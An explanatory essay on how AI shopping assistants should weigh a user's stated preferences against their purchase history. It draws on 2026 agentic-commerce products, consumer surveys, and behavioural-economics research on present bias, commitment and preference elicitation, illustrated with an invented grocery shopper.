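# Should shopping assistants follow users' stated preferences or their habitual choices?

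## What shopping assistants know about their users, and where the conflict lies

A shopping assistant is an AI system that recommends products to a user or buys them on the user's behalf. It can draw on what the user asks for and what the user has bought before. Often the two agree, but some users ask for cheap, healthy groceries after a year of buying expensive, sugary ones. The assistant's developers have to decide, deliberately or by default, which should count for more. Economists and philosophers argued about versions of this problem long before software could place orders.

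### What the assistants can do

By late 2026, the large American shopping assistants do much more than suggest products. In May 2026, Amazon merged its shopping chatbot, Rufus, into its voice assistant, Alexa, and called the result Alexa for Shopping. According to Amazon, customers can set up a "Scheduled Action" that adds items such as paper towels or healthy children's snacks to their cart every month, but they still review the cart and pay themselves. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that another feature, Auto-Buy, buys a product automatically once its price reaches the customer's target. A third, Buy for Me, places orders with other retailers using the customer's main address and credit card.

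Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched an "Instant Checkout" feature in ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it. In September 2026 the company released dots, personal agents that take on continuing tasks across a user's apps, and in November it gave them a way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, though OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time. OpenAI first offered the wallet to US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. It extended the wallet to US users of the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots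 opens up*.

Google's version relies on conditions the user sets in advance. *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) describes a cart that works across many merchants and a payment system in which the user specifies brands, products and a spending limit. The agent buys only when an offer meets those terms. According to Google's help page, a simpler feature called agentic checkout completes a purchase only if the final price does not exceed the total the user confirmed.

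Walmart has its own assistant, Sparky, and in October 2026 it announced terms for other companies' assistants. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced "Agent Profiles," which give each outside agent a profile in the customer's account with a spending limit that the customer sets. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) gives $50 and $100 as examples. Amazon, by contrast, started blocking Meta's personal agent, Muse, 12 days after Meta launched it, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Everything-PR News' *Best Agentic Commerce Cases* (2026), a trade-press roundup, includes the grocery delivery company Instacart alongside Amazon and Walmart.

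### What the assistants store

A retailer's own assistant is best placed to know its user. Alexa for Shopping combines a customer's past purchases with their conversations across Amazon's website, app and Echo speakers, plus details such as family members, pets and dietary needs. Customers can ask what information it has about them and correct it, and Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* links to a page where they can review and manage past conversations.

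The assistant may apply some of this information more broadly than the customer intended. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer once mentioned preferring organic produce, and the assistant considers that preference in later answers and search results. The customer may have meant it as a lasting rule or may have been talking about one dinner. Customers set other rules deliberately. One of Amazon's sample Scheduled Actions adds a sunscreen to the cart if the price falls to $10 and the customer hasn't bought any in the last two months. In that case, the customer has told the assistant exactly how to use their purchase history.

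An assistant from outside the store starts with different information. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory carries a user's preferences, projects and constraints from one chat into the next, and The Decoder reported that its shopping tool uses that memory to recommend products. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that dots learn what matters to a user and look for ways to help before the user asks. None of this gives the assistant a list of what the user bought last month. Soper and Day (2025) pointed out in *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas* that retailers have long guarded purchase histories from rivals. That barrier may be weakening, since dots can now sign in to websites for the user and could presumably read the order history there. For now, though, a store's assistant is probably more likely to rely too much on the user's habits,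 while an outside agent is more likely to know only what its user has said.

### How much buying people would hand over

Few people say they want AI to decide what they buy. Gartner (2026), a research company that advises marketers, among others, surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026. The share who would let AI make purchase decisions peaked at 11%, in low-stakes categories such as personal care and household supplies. Many more would let AI narrow the options, with 31% accepting this for household supplies and 28% for personal electronics. The sample is small (if it were random, the margin of error on the 11% would be a little over three points), but the gap between 11% and 31% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

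*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives a higher figure: 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. This need not contradict Gartner, since someone may be happy to let an agent pay for a kettle without wanting it to choose which one to buy.

Their caution has some basis. Wahba also describes a test in which the payments company Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the 330 trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. Visa is one of OpenAI's partners in the wallet and would benefit if agents succeeded, which makes the poor result easier to believe. Groceries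 may well be easier, because the shopper buys much the same things every week and leaves a record.

Other research points the same way:

- In a separate Gartner survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it told them. 62% said that information from the tools ended up wasting their time.
- Shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. This sounds worse than it is, since people in a shop also pass over most of what they look at.
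- Most users still check a recommendation before buying, above all for costly or health-related products, as Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026), in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags*, found.
- Morning Consult polled 1,000 US adults for Visa in October 2025, and 60% wanted to understand better how AI shopping tools use their personal data.

Regret is the more informative measure when a shopper's request conflicts with their habits, because by then the shopper knows how the purchase turned out. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports a SmartCustomer survey that found some shoppers regret following AI advice. But a shopper can regret a purchase because the product was bad or because it was the wrong thing for them to want, and an assistant would need to know which.

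All the figures on willingness to delegate are self-reported, so, like stated shopping preferences, they may not match what people do. Actual delegation could be higher once it takes one tap, or lower after the first wrong delivery.

### One shopper, three baskets

Ruth, an invented shopper, orders her groceries online every week. She asks her assistant to keep the weekly shop under $90 and to buy less sugary food. Her last 20 orders average $118, and 17 of them include cola.

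A *stated preference* is something a user tells the assistant they want, as Ruth does here. It can be a request, a setting or a *standing instruction*, which the user intends to apply to future purchases until they change it. A *habitual choice* is what the user tends to buy, according to their purchase history. Ruth usually buys cola and spends about $118.

How much Ruth's habit should count depends partly on whether people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. If it holds for Ruth, the 17 orders with cola are good evidence that she wants cola, and her request looks more like a wish than a plan. One well-known reason to doubt the assumption is *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to reverse choices they made in advance. Ruth might leave cola out of an order due on Thursday (an *advance choice*)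 and then pick up a bottle on Wednesday evening because it is in front of her (an *immediate choice*). Revealed preference alone gives no way to rank these choices, since she made both.

Here are three baskets that the assistant could build, with invented prices.

| | From the request | From the history | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables, bread, milk, eggs, chicken, rice | Store brands, $66 | Her usual brands, $78 | Store brands, $66 |
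| Drinks | Sparkling water, $5 | Two packs of cola, $16 | One pack of cola, $8 |
| Breakfast | Plain oats, $4 | Sweetened cereal, $7 | Plain oats, $4 |
| Snacks | Fruit, $9 | Cookies and ice cream, $17 | Fruit and a few cookies, $10 |
| **Total** | **$84** | **$118** | **$88** |

The history basket repeats last week's shop and ignores Ruth's request. The request basket respects the limit and cuts out the sugar, but it is harder to build than it looks because her request doesn't name any foods. If the assistant ignores her history completely, it has to fill the list from a general idea of what people eat, and it may well include oats, which she can't stand. It also can't tell what counts as "less" without a record of how much sugary food she buys now.

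The mixed basket arguably meets the request in full, since it costs $88, under the $90 limit, and holds less sugary food than usual. If Ruth privately meant to give up cola, it still falls short of what she wanted. The assistant could also have combined her request and her purchase history by splitting the difference on price, but the resulting $101 basket would break the one limit she stated exactly. The history fills gaps in her request in the $88 basket, but overrides part of it in the $101 basket.

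The store has an interest in which basket she gets, since it would rather sell $118 of groceries than $84. Wahba notes that users of Walmart's Sparky spent 35% more per order than the average customer. That doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, because people planning a big shop may be more likely to use an assistant. It does mean that a retailer would have little reason to object to an assistant that follows users' habits.

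### Three different conflicts

Ruth has made one request so far, and only her past orders conflict with it. She placed all 20 of them before she mentioned either aim, so they can't show whether she is serious. They do show how big a change she is asking for, which is a cut of $28 a week, or nearly a quarter of her usual bill.

Now suppose that Ruth saved both aims as a setting ten weeks ago, and that ten of the 20 orders came afterwards. The conflict is then between a standing instruction and her order history. Only three of the 20 orders had no cola, so at least seven of the ten recent ones included it while the instruction was on file. Ruth may have dropped the aim, or she may still hold it but keep failing, and have saved the setting because she expected to. The orders fit either explanation. If the assistant kept adding cola because Ruth always buys it, the orders are also partly a record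 of the assistant's behaviour, and treating them as evidence of her preference would be circular. Walmart's plan, as Rijo reports it, helps a little by keeping an agent's orders separate from the shopper's own.

A new request can also conflict with a standing instruction. Ruth has saved a setting for less sugary food, but on Friday she types that she wants two packs of cola. Both are stated preferences, so choosing between her words and her behaviour doesn't resolve the conflict. Her history fits the cola, but that is a poor reason to order it if she saved the setting to resist that habit. She may have guests on Saturday and want a single exception, or she may have changed her mind about sugar altogether. Or she may have saved the setting for moments like Friday evening. An assistant that always obeys the latest message will be right in the first two cases and wrong in the last, and it can't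 tell from her message which case applies.

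## Why people's purchases depart from what they say they want

Ruth has asked her shopping assistant for less sugary food, but 17 of her last 20 orders contain cola. Developers need some idea of why her request and her orders conflict before the assistant acts on either. She may give in to temptation every week. The cola may be for her teenage son, or it may be on a saved list she hasn't looked at since spring. She may have only just decided to cut down, after bad news from her doctor on Tuesday. Or she may not much mind about sugar and have typed the request because it sounded sensible. Her order history could look the same in all of these cases, but the right response differs.

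Economists have studied temptation much more closely than the other explanations, and they have a precise model of it.

### The beta-delta model

In the standard economic account of choice over time, a person discounts future enjoyment by a constant factor, δ (delta), for each period of delay. She may be very impatient, but she doesn't change her mind just because the day arrives. *Time Preferences*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, gives the example that someone who prefers a salad to a burger for lunch today should also prefer the salad for lunch next Monday.

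The beta-delta model adds a second factor, β (beta), which shrinks everything that isn't happening now. If u₀ is what a person enjoys today, u₁ what she enjoys in the next period and so on, she chooses whatever gives the highest value of

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β equals 1, this is the standard account again. When β is below 1, the person has present bias.

Suppose that eating a bag of crisps gives Ruth 8 units of enjoyment but causes her 7 units of harm later, through worse health or regret. Eating fruit gives her 3 units of enjoyment and causes no later harm. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1.

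| | Chosen in advance | Chosen on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 0.6 × (8 − 7) = 0.6 | 8 − 0.6 × 7 = 3.8 |
| Fruit | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 3 |

When Ruth chooses in advance, the pleasure and the downside of the crisps are both in the future, so β shrinks them equally and she picks fruit. When she chooses on the spot, the pleasure is immediate and β shrinks only the downside, so she picks crisps. With these numbers, she reverses her choice whenever β is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

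Impatience alone would not produce the reversal. If β were 1 and δ were 0.6, Ruth would still take the crisps on the spot, by 3.8 to 3, but she would also have ordered them one period ahead, by 2.28 to 1.8. A history of buying crisps is therefore not enough to show present bias. To show it, we would also need evidence that her advance and immediate choices differ.

The model doesn't specify whether Ruth knows her own β. Economists call people "sophisticated" if they foresee their reversals and "naive" if they expect to stick to the plan. Sophisticated people may want a *commitment*, a restriction on their own later choices, but naive people see no need for one. If Ruth is sophisticated, she might want a setting that stops her from adding crisps after Monday.

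### Orders changed at the door

The closest test of the model with groceries is Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger's *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020). They ran a free home-delivery programme for 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income neighbourhoods, 218 in Chicago and 171 in Los Angeles. The customers didn't know they were in an experiment. About a week before delivery, each filled a $10 basket from 20 foods priced at $1 each. Half the foods were fruit and vegetables, and half were sweets or salty snacks.

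At the door, the delivery person showed the customer the basket, then brought out extra food from the same list and made a surprise offer of up to four swaps. Customers could have ordered any basket the swaps made possible, so anyone who swapped was choosing a basket they had passed over a week earlier.

Before the researchers offered customers a way to rule out swaps, 46% changed at least one order. Of the 203 changed orders, 112 altered the balance between produce and snacks, and 96 of those moved it towards snacks. Those 96 were less than half of all the changed orders, however. Most of the others swapped items for similar ones, which looks more like a change of mood than a lapse.

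Careless swapping would also have shifted baskets somewhat towards snacks, because they held more produce than snacks to begin with, especially in Los Angeles. Sadoff and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that allows for chance shocks to what each customer wants, and they still reject the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same. In their estimates, the value customers placed on fruit and vegetables fell by about a quarter between ordering and delivery, and by about half among customers who swapped. Produce might also have looked worse than expected on arrival, so their Los Angeles list included mostly perishable snacks, such as fresh bakery goods. Customers there still tended to swap towards snacks.

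The effect on the food itself is modest. Averaged over everyone, including those who changed nothing, baskets had about 0.2 fewer produce items and about 60 more calories, on a base of roughly 3,000.

A customer's choice on a single delivery is also a poor guide to how they generally behave. In Los Angeles, 85 customers got the surprise offer twice. Of the 34 who swapped the first time, 28 swapped again, but so did 29 of the 51 who had kept their first order. An assistant that labelled users as impulsive or steady after one week would have mislabelled many of them.

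### Who takes up commitment

Before a later delivery, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers whether they wanted the chance to swap again or would rather commit to their order, and 53% committed at some point. Customers who had changed their orders were less likely to commit than those who had changed nothing (44% against 60%), the opposite of what we would expect if people committed because they needed to. The gap appeared in both cities, although 34% of customers committed in Chicago and 78% in Los Angeles, where the researchers asked right after customers ordered and used different wording.

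Sadoff and colleagues read this as a sign that people with the largest self-control problems are the least aware of them. That may be right, but a customer who swapped an unwanted cabbage for carrots also has a good reason to keep that option. Many of the changes were like for like, so some people who declined commitment probably just found the tray useful.

Other evidence on who commits to choices in advance is mixed. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) had 73 students at a Bavarian college canteen choose lunches a week ahead and again on the day. When they let students lock in the advance choice, 52% did. They conclude that the students who declined were the present-biased ones, because on the day those students switched to main dishes with less fruit and vegetables and didn't make up for it at dessert. The evidence for this is weak because both groups,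 of 38 and 35 students, moved towards less healthy main dishes by amounts that such small samples can't tell apart. Danzer and Zeidler also cite three studies that found present-biased people were more likely to commit.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest reason not to infer much from people's take-up of commitment contracts. In an experiment with 1,248 people, about half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more often also took one to go less often. A single self-control problem is unlikely to call for both, so some people were presumably agreeing to whatever they were offered. The researchers found little association between taking a contract and being time-inconsistent, and when they made people more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. They estimate that offering the contracts left consumers worse off overall.

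People who want a commitment can still choose a bad one. *When Commitment Fails* reports an experiment in which low-income bank clients designed their own savings plans and set the penalties for missing a payment. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

If an assistant offers a lock on unhealthy food, the users who switch it on may mostly be those who would have kept to their plans anyway. Ruth's saved setting for less sugar is evidence that she once wanted less sugar, but much weaker evidence about whether she has trouble resisting it. A user who never saves such a setting may have more trouble than she does.

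### Whether the swaps did harm

To decide whether to hold customers to their advance orders, we need to know whether the swaps made them worse off. Philosophers dispute which choices should count in judging that. Sadoff and colleagues calculated the answer in three ways.

Researchers estimated how much each customer's choices favoured fruit and vegetables, fat, carbohydrates and protein, and used these weights to value every food. The *advance measure* takes the weights from the basket ordered a week ahead, and the *immediate measure* takes them from the basket kept at delivery, after any swaps. The *unambiguous measure* uses only the foods the customer didn't swap, which were either in both baskets or in neither. If the foods in both baskets are nearly all vegetables, this measure counts trading an orange for crisps as a loss, even though the customer chose the orange in advance and the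 crisps at delivery.

By the advance measure, the median change lost the customer about 4% of the order's value. By the immediate measure, the median change was a gain of about 5.5%. By the unambiguous measure, the median effect was very close to zero, and 102 of the 203 changes were losses. In 68 cases, the advance and immediate measures gave different results on whether the change did harm, and the unambiguous measure matched each of them 34 times. By this standard, an assistant that treated the earlier plan as the real preference in those 68 cases would have been wrong in half of them.

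Sadoff and colleagues then simulated three policies on the 474 orders that customers placed before any commitment was offered. The table shows the share of orders that each policy makes worse and, in brackets, the share it improves.

| Simulated policy | Advance measure | Immediate measure | Unambiguous measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer commitment to everyone | 5.9% (12.5%) | 11.2% (7.2%) | 8.7% (9.7%) |
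| Hold everyone to the advance order | 14.1% (28.7%) | 28.1% (14.8%) | 21.3% (21.5%) |
| Hold only those whose swaps do harm on the unambiguous measure | 0.2% (21.3%) | 7.0% (14.6%) | 0% (21.5%) |

Offering people the chance to commit to their advance order does little good or harm, because over 80% of the orders came from people who either hadn't changed anything or would decline the offer. It is predicted to lead to about 1% more fruit and vegetables and 2% fewer sweets. Holding everyone to their advance order roughly triples those effects, but on the unambiguous measure it harms almost exactly as many people as it helps.

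The tailored policy looks far better, but some of its advantage is built in. The researchers select people using the unambiguous measure, so the policy can't harm anyone on that measure. They also use the same orders to select people and to score the policy, and each person's weights come from a choice among just 20 foods. A fair test would select people using one set of orders and score the policy on later orders. A shopping assistant with two years of records could run that test if they include both advance and immediate choices by the same person.

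### Orders placed days ahead

People usually choose online groceries in advance, so their purchase histories are less impulsive than is commonly assumed. If Ruth orders on Monday for Thursday, she won't drink the cola for at least three days. With that delay, fruit beats crisps by 1.8 to 0.6 in the earlier example. Under the simple beta-delta model, she has no particular reason to keep ordering cola, so if she orders it every week, there is probably another explanation.

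In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010) studied how online grocery orders vary with the delay before delivery. They used a year of records from a North American online grocer, covering over a million orders, to compare orders the same customer placed for delivery one to five days later. They paid 154 people to rate 117 grocery categories by how much each was a "want" (an indulgence) or a "should" (a virtuous choice).

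Customers spent about 2% less, or $2.70, for each extra day between finishing the order and receiving it. Among orders placed two to five days ahead, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points and cut the share on treats by 0.04 points. The direction of these effects fits the theory, but the effects are tiny. Ordering five days ahead instead of two moves about a dollar of a $155 order into fresh food.

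Next-day orders, which should have been the most indulgent, did not fit this pattern. They contained about the same proportions of "want" and "should" goods as orders placed two days ahead, and if anything were slightly healthier. This exception matters because most customers in the data finished their orders the day before delivery. To look for an explanation, Milkman and colleagues surveyed 230 people. Those who imagined ordering for the next day listed more food for specific planned meals and less for stocking the pantry than those who imagined a longer wait, and people said that food for planned meals was more likely to be "should" food. A short delay may therefore make people both more impulsive and more practical, with the two effects cancelling out.

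Another possibility is that people already treat the next day as the future. Danzer and Zeidler cite two studies of money choices in which delaying the first payment by even a few hours markedly reduced present bias. If the same is true of groceries, nearly all of the orders that Milkman and colleagues analysed were choices made in advance, and we would expect the differences between them to be small.

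Milkman and colleagues also caution that their data can't show whether ordering further ahead causes people to choose healthier food. People may plan five days ahead in the same circumstances in which they would eat well anyway. Spending may be lower on orders placed further ahead simply because people ordering for tomorrow know better what they have run out of.

An assistant should record how long each past purchase took to arrive. A bottle bought in the shop and an order that arrives within the hour are immediate choices. A weekly delivery is mostly chosen in advance, although the customer still decides later when to eat the food. Temptation is a reasonable guess if Ruth buys cola only in quick top-up orders, but a much weaker one if she orders it four days ahead.

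### Present focus and the grocery bill

Sadoff and colleagues inferred present bias from people's food choices. In *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023) measured it separately, using money, and then tested whether it predicted what people bought. They asked 807 low-income shoppers across the United States two questions. The first offered a choice between $50 in a week and a larger amount later, up to $63 after about half a year. The second moved every payment a week earlier, so the $50 was available immediately. Each answer had a 1-in-50 chance of being paid out. The researchers called shoppers *present-focused* if they were less willing to wait when they could have the money immediately. They prefer this term to "present-biased" because their questions can't show whether the pattern is a bias.

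Present focus did predict food choices. A shopper one standard deviation higher on the measure spent $0.50 less on fruit and vegetables per trip, about a tenth of the average, and reported eating 0.23 fewer servings a day. Present-focused shoppers also ate less fruit and vegetables than their purchases implied. Similarly, Danzer and Zeidler (2025), in *Food Waste and Dynamic Inconsistency*, found in a national German survey that more present-biased people wasted more food. They investigate the explanation that people buy healthy food with good intentions and then put off eating it until it spoils. For such people, the purchase history overstates how healthily they eat. An assistant has no record of the food they leave uneaten, and sending more vegetables would add to the waste.

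Only about 9% of the shoppers that Brownback and colleagues tested showed present focus, meaning they became less patient when money was available immediately. About 16% became more patient, and the rest answered the same way whether or not the money was immediate. The researchers designed the measure to rank people rather than to count how many are present-focused, so the true share could well be higher. Even so, a developer would be going well beyond this evidence by assuming that most users with a history of buying sugary products are struggling against temptation.

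Price had a much larger effect. Brownback and colleagues gave some shoppers a 30% discount, either on fruit and vegetables or on their choice of fruit and vegetables or baked goods. These shoppers spent $10.12 per trip on fruit and vegetables, while shoppers with no discount spent $4.03. Some of the difference may be due to stocking up, but it is much larger than the $0.50 associated with present focus.

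### Why a changed choice proves so little

Suppose that each Monday Ruth orders fruit for Thursday because she will most likely want it. On two Thursdays out of five, she has had a bad day and would prefer crisps. She will therefore want to change 40% of her orders, always from fruit to crisps. This doesn't make her inconsistent, because when she ordered she didn't know what kind of day she would have.

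Strack and Taubinsky (2026) study experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again after learning more. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences, the choices rule out consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one. People rarely reverse themselves so completely. More than half of the customers to whom Sadoff and colleagues gave an unexpected chance to swap items at delivery changed nothing, so the swaps can't show whether customers' preferences were consistent without further assumptions about what they learned during the week.

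Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can detect inconsistency when they can measure in money how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Roughly, if Ruth's Monday valuation is an unbiased forecast, it should match the average of her Thursday valuations, across good days and bad. If on Monday she would give up a dollar to have fruit instead of crisps on Thursday, but on the average Thursday she would give up a dollar to have crisps instead, new information doesn't explain the difference. A shopping assistant often sees prices and discounts change, so it could in principle make this comparison, though it would need many orders from one person.

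Household spending records don't necessarily show time inconsistency either. In *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, Cosaert and Potoms could explain Spanish households' purchases without it by allowing for the pleasure people take in looking forward to things. However, their data are quarterly and would hide most changes that happen over a few days.

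Direct experiments give conflicting results on how common present bias is in food choices. In the Bavarian canteen, Danzer and Zeidler found no reversal for the meal as a whole. Students chose less healthy main dishes on the day than they had a week ahead, but they also chose healthier desserts, and the two roughly balanced. The students' food choices were also unrelated to their choices about money. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* reports a much larger experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students, who showed strong present bias for both food and money, with a moderate correlation between the two. Neither group is much like the users of a shopping assistant, but the canteen result does suggest judging the whole basket before treating one item as a failure of will.

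### Telling the causes apart

Most of the other explanations for Ruth's cola purchases haven't been tested in an experiment as careful as the one at the door, so the signs below are partly inferred from how each cause should work.

Purchases driven by *habit and inattention* should look the same at every delay. Danzer and Zeidler note that people fall back on eating routines to save mental effort, and a "buy again" button saves even more. If Ruth reorders a saved list, her 17 orders with cola may represent one decision and 16 repetitions. The best sign of habit is how a shopper responds when something interrupts the routine. The assistant can propose a reasonable substitute, which a shopper buying out of habit will often accept without complaint.

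If *price and availability* are the cause, purchases should change when prices or stock change. Ruth may buy expensive brands because the store brand is usually sold out by the time she orders, in which case her $118 bill reflects what the store had rather than what she prefers. The assistant should then look for a cheaper way to meet the request. Sensitivity to price doesn't rule out temptation, however. Brownback and colleagues found that present-focused shoppers raised their spending on fruit and vegetables more than others did when those foods were discounted. A discount may therefore help whether the cause is price or temptation.

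*Buying for others* shows up in quantities that one person is unlikely to get through, or in purchases that stop when somebody is away. Sadoff and colleagues found that customers who had more children with them at delivery than at sign-up were no more likely to swap items. But that finding concerns last-minute changes, and is little evidence of who the drinks in a regular order are for. Ruth's assistant could ask her once who the cola is for, then apply her request to the rest of the basket.

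*Changed circumstances* should produce a shift in purchases at a particular date, often across several kinds of product at once. After a diagnosis or a pay cut, last year's orders reflect different needs, and the assistant should give them little weight. Some changes last only an afternoon. *Probe* (2023) gives the example of people who buy too much food because they shop on an empty stomach. This is *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that one will later want what one wants now, and it can distort even an order placed days ahead. Sadoff and colleagues found no significant link between becoming very hungry and swapping, so hunger doesn't explain every odd purchase.

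A pause before buying may help with both passing states and temptation. In *Behavioral Food Subsidies* (2020), Brownback, Imas and Kuhn let low-income shoppers choose their discount and made them wait before shopping. Together, the two changes raised healthy purchases by 61% compared with a discount that gave shoppers no choice.

*Statements made to look good* are the hardest to identify, because someone who only claims an aim can have the same purchase history as someone who holds it but keeps failing. Sadoff and colleagues worried that Chicago customers in their experiment had turned down the swaps to save the delivery person trouble, so they rewrote the question for Los Angeles. Raeburn, Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016) found that present bias was linked to how much people said health and weight control mattered in choosing food, and less consistently to what they reported eating. They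 interpret this as a gap between what people would ideally eat and what they do eat, but some of it could be a gap between what people say and what they care about. An assistant can check whether the user acts on the aim when doing so is easy. Someone who turns down a low-sugar version at the same price, in an order placed five days ahead, probably either doesn't hold the aim very strongly or dislikes the taste of sweeteners.

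| Cause of the gap | Sign in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Advance orders follow the request; quick purchases of the same goods don't | Encourage earlier orders, add a pause, offer a commitment without expecting much take-up |
| Habit and inattention | The item recurs at every delay, often from a saved list; the user keeps a substitute | Point out the repeat purchase and propose a replacement |
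| Price and availability | Purchases shift when prices, discounts or stock change | Find a cheaper or available product that meets the request |
| Buying for others | Quantities are too large for one person, or purchases stop when someone is away | Ask whom the item is for and apply the request to the rest |
| Changed circumstances | Several categories shift after one date, or one unusual order stands alone | Discount old orders after a lasting change; ignore a one-off |
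| Statement made to look good | The user passes over easy, equally cheap ways to meet the aim, even well in advance | Ask about a specific trade-off, in private, and don't enforce the aim |

Several causes can operate at once, and Ruth's son may well be drinking cola that she also finds hard to resist. Her assistant can still learn a good deal by proposing sparkling water in place of cola in an order due four days later, making the change easy to see and undo. If Ruth keeps the water and doesn't order cola again, she was probably buying it out of habit. If she puts the cola back straight away, temptation is an unlikely reason, and the assistant should ask whom it is for or whether she still wants to cut down. If, week after week, she keeps the water on Monday but orders cola for immediate delivery on Thursday night, present bias is a plausible cause. A store's assistant would miss this last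 pattern if she bought the Thursday bottle at the corner shop.

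## Whether instructions or past choices tell an agent more

Trying out substitutes on Ruth takes weeks, and her assistant has to fill this Thursday's basket now. Does her request or her order history better predict what she will choose next? A developer can learn from the answer how informative each source is, but not what the assistant ought to buy when the two conflict.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports the most direct test. It used lotteries instead of groceries, which keeps the comparison clean but limits how far the results apply to shopping.

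### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

The researchers recruited US adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. With those choices still on view, they wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made 13 new, similar choices. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received only the person's original choices, another received only the prompt, and each predicted the new choices. People had a reason to take care because their bonus could depend on the lotteries an agent picked for them.

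| What the model knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices helped slightly more than prompts. Prompts added about six percentage points to the 65% baseline and past choices added about nine, a difference of less than half a question out of 13.

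The baseline was 65%, rather than the 50% a coin toss would score, partly because one lottery was plainly better in some pairs and a model can guess what most people would do. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) found a similar advantage in more ordinary decisions. A language model estimated how a new user would trade price against other features before it had seen any of the user's choices. Across seven datasets, including cars, beer and credit cards, these estimates improved accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over starting with no assumptions. On most of the datasets, describing only the task worked almost as well as adding details about the user. An assistant may therefore choose sensibly for a new customer while knowing very little about them.

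Two choices on the harder questions were enough to match the average prompt, but two on easy questions were not, presumably because nearly everyone answers the easy ones alike. Similarly, Ruth's assistant learns little from her weekly milk purchase and more from the time she paid extra for one brand of coffee when a cheaper one was in stock. But two purchases won't be enough for a whole grocery order, because a supermarket has thousands of products, whereas a lottery has only a few features.

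*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) found that examples of other people's choices improved a model's predictions, but a customer's own past choices improved them more.

### Why the prompts fell short

When Claude wrote a prompt based on a person's 13 choices, the prompt predicted about as well as the choices themselves. Text can evidently carry the information, so Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's prompts were also much longer, averaging about 1,550 characters, compared with 239 for the prompts people wrote. The choice of model matters too, since prompts written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than the human ones.

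Some preferences are hard to describe. Suppose someone chooses $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40. The same person may well prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. This pattern violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, because the only difference between the two pairs is that both chances of winning are divided by four in the second. An agent told to "play it safe" would predict the first choice but probably get the second wrong.

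The experiment included questions designed to detect up to four such patterns per person. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of predictions from prompts by 4.1 points and of predictions from choices by 2.6 points. For people who showed none, the two kinds of prediction were about equally accurate. If shopping is similar, a customer with one simple rule can state it, but past orders better represent a customer who wants cheap food except for bread, coffee and anything for guests.

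Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People mostly don't know which group they are in. When the researchers asked each person to pick which of the two agents should act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, leaving out ties, which is not significantly better than chance. With roughly 195 people in that comparison, the true figure could be from about 49% to 63%, so people may have a modest ability to tell which agent is more accurate for them. They generally picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. If accuracy is the goal, many users will therefore choose wrongly, even when they feel confident, if a settings page asks them whether to go by their words or their habits.

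### Films and emails

Past choices aren't always a better guide than stated preferences. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) asked 153 people to describe the films they like and to name five examples. Recommendations based on the descriptions were about as good as those based on the examples, and combining the two added little. People also wrote the descriptions faster, taking a median of 67 seconds compared with nearly three minutes for the examples.

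This result may slightly overstate the value of stated preferences. People had not seen most of the films they rated, and judged them from a picture and a short plot summary. Their ratings were closer to another statement of taste than to a record of what they would watch when tired. The model was also an early one, and newer models may benefit more from having both sources.

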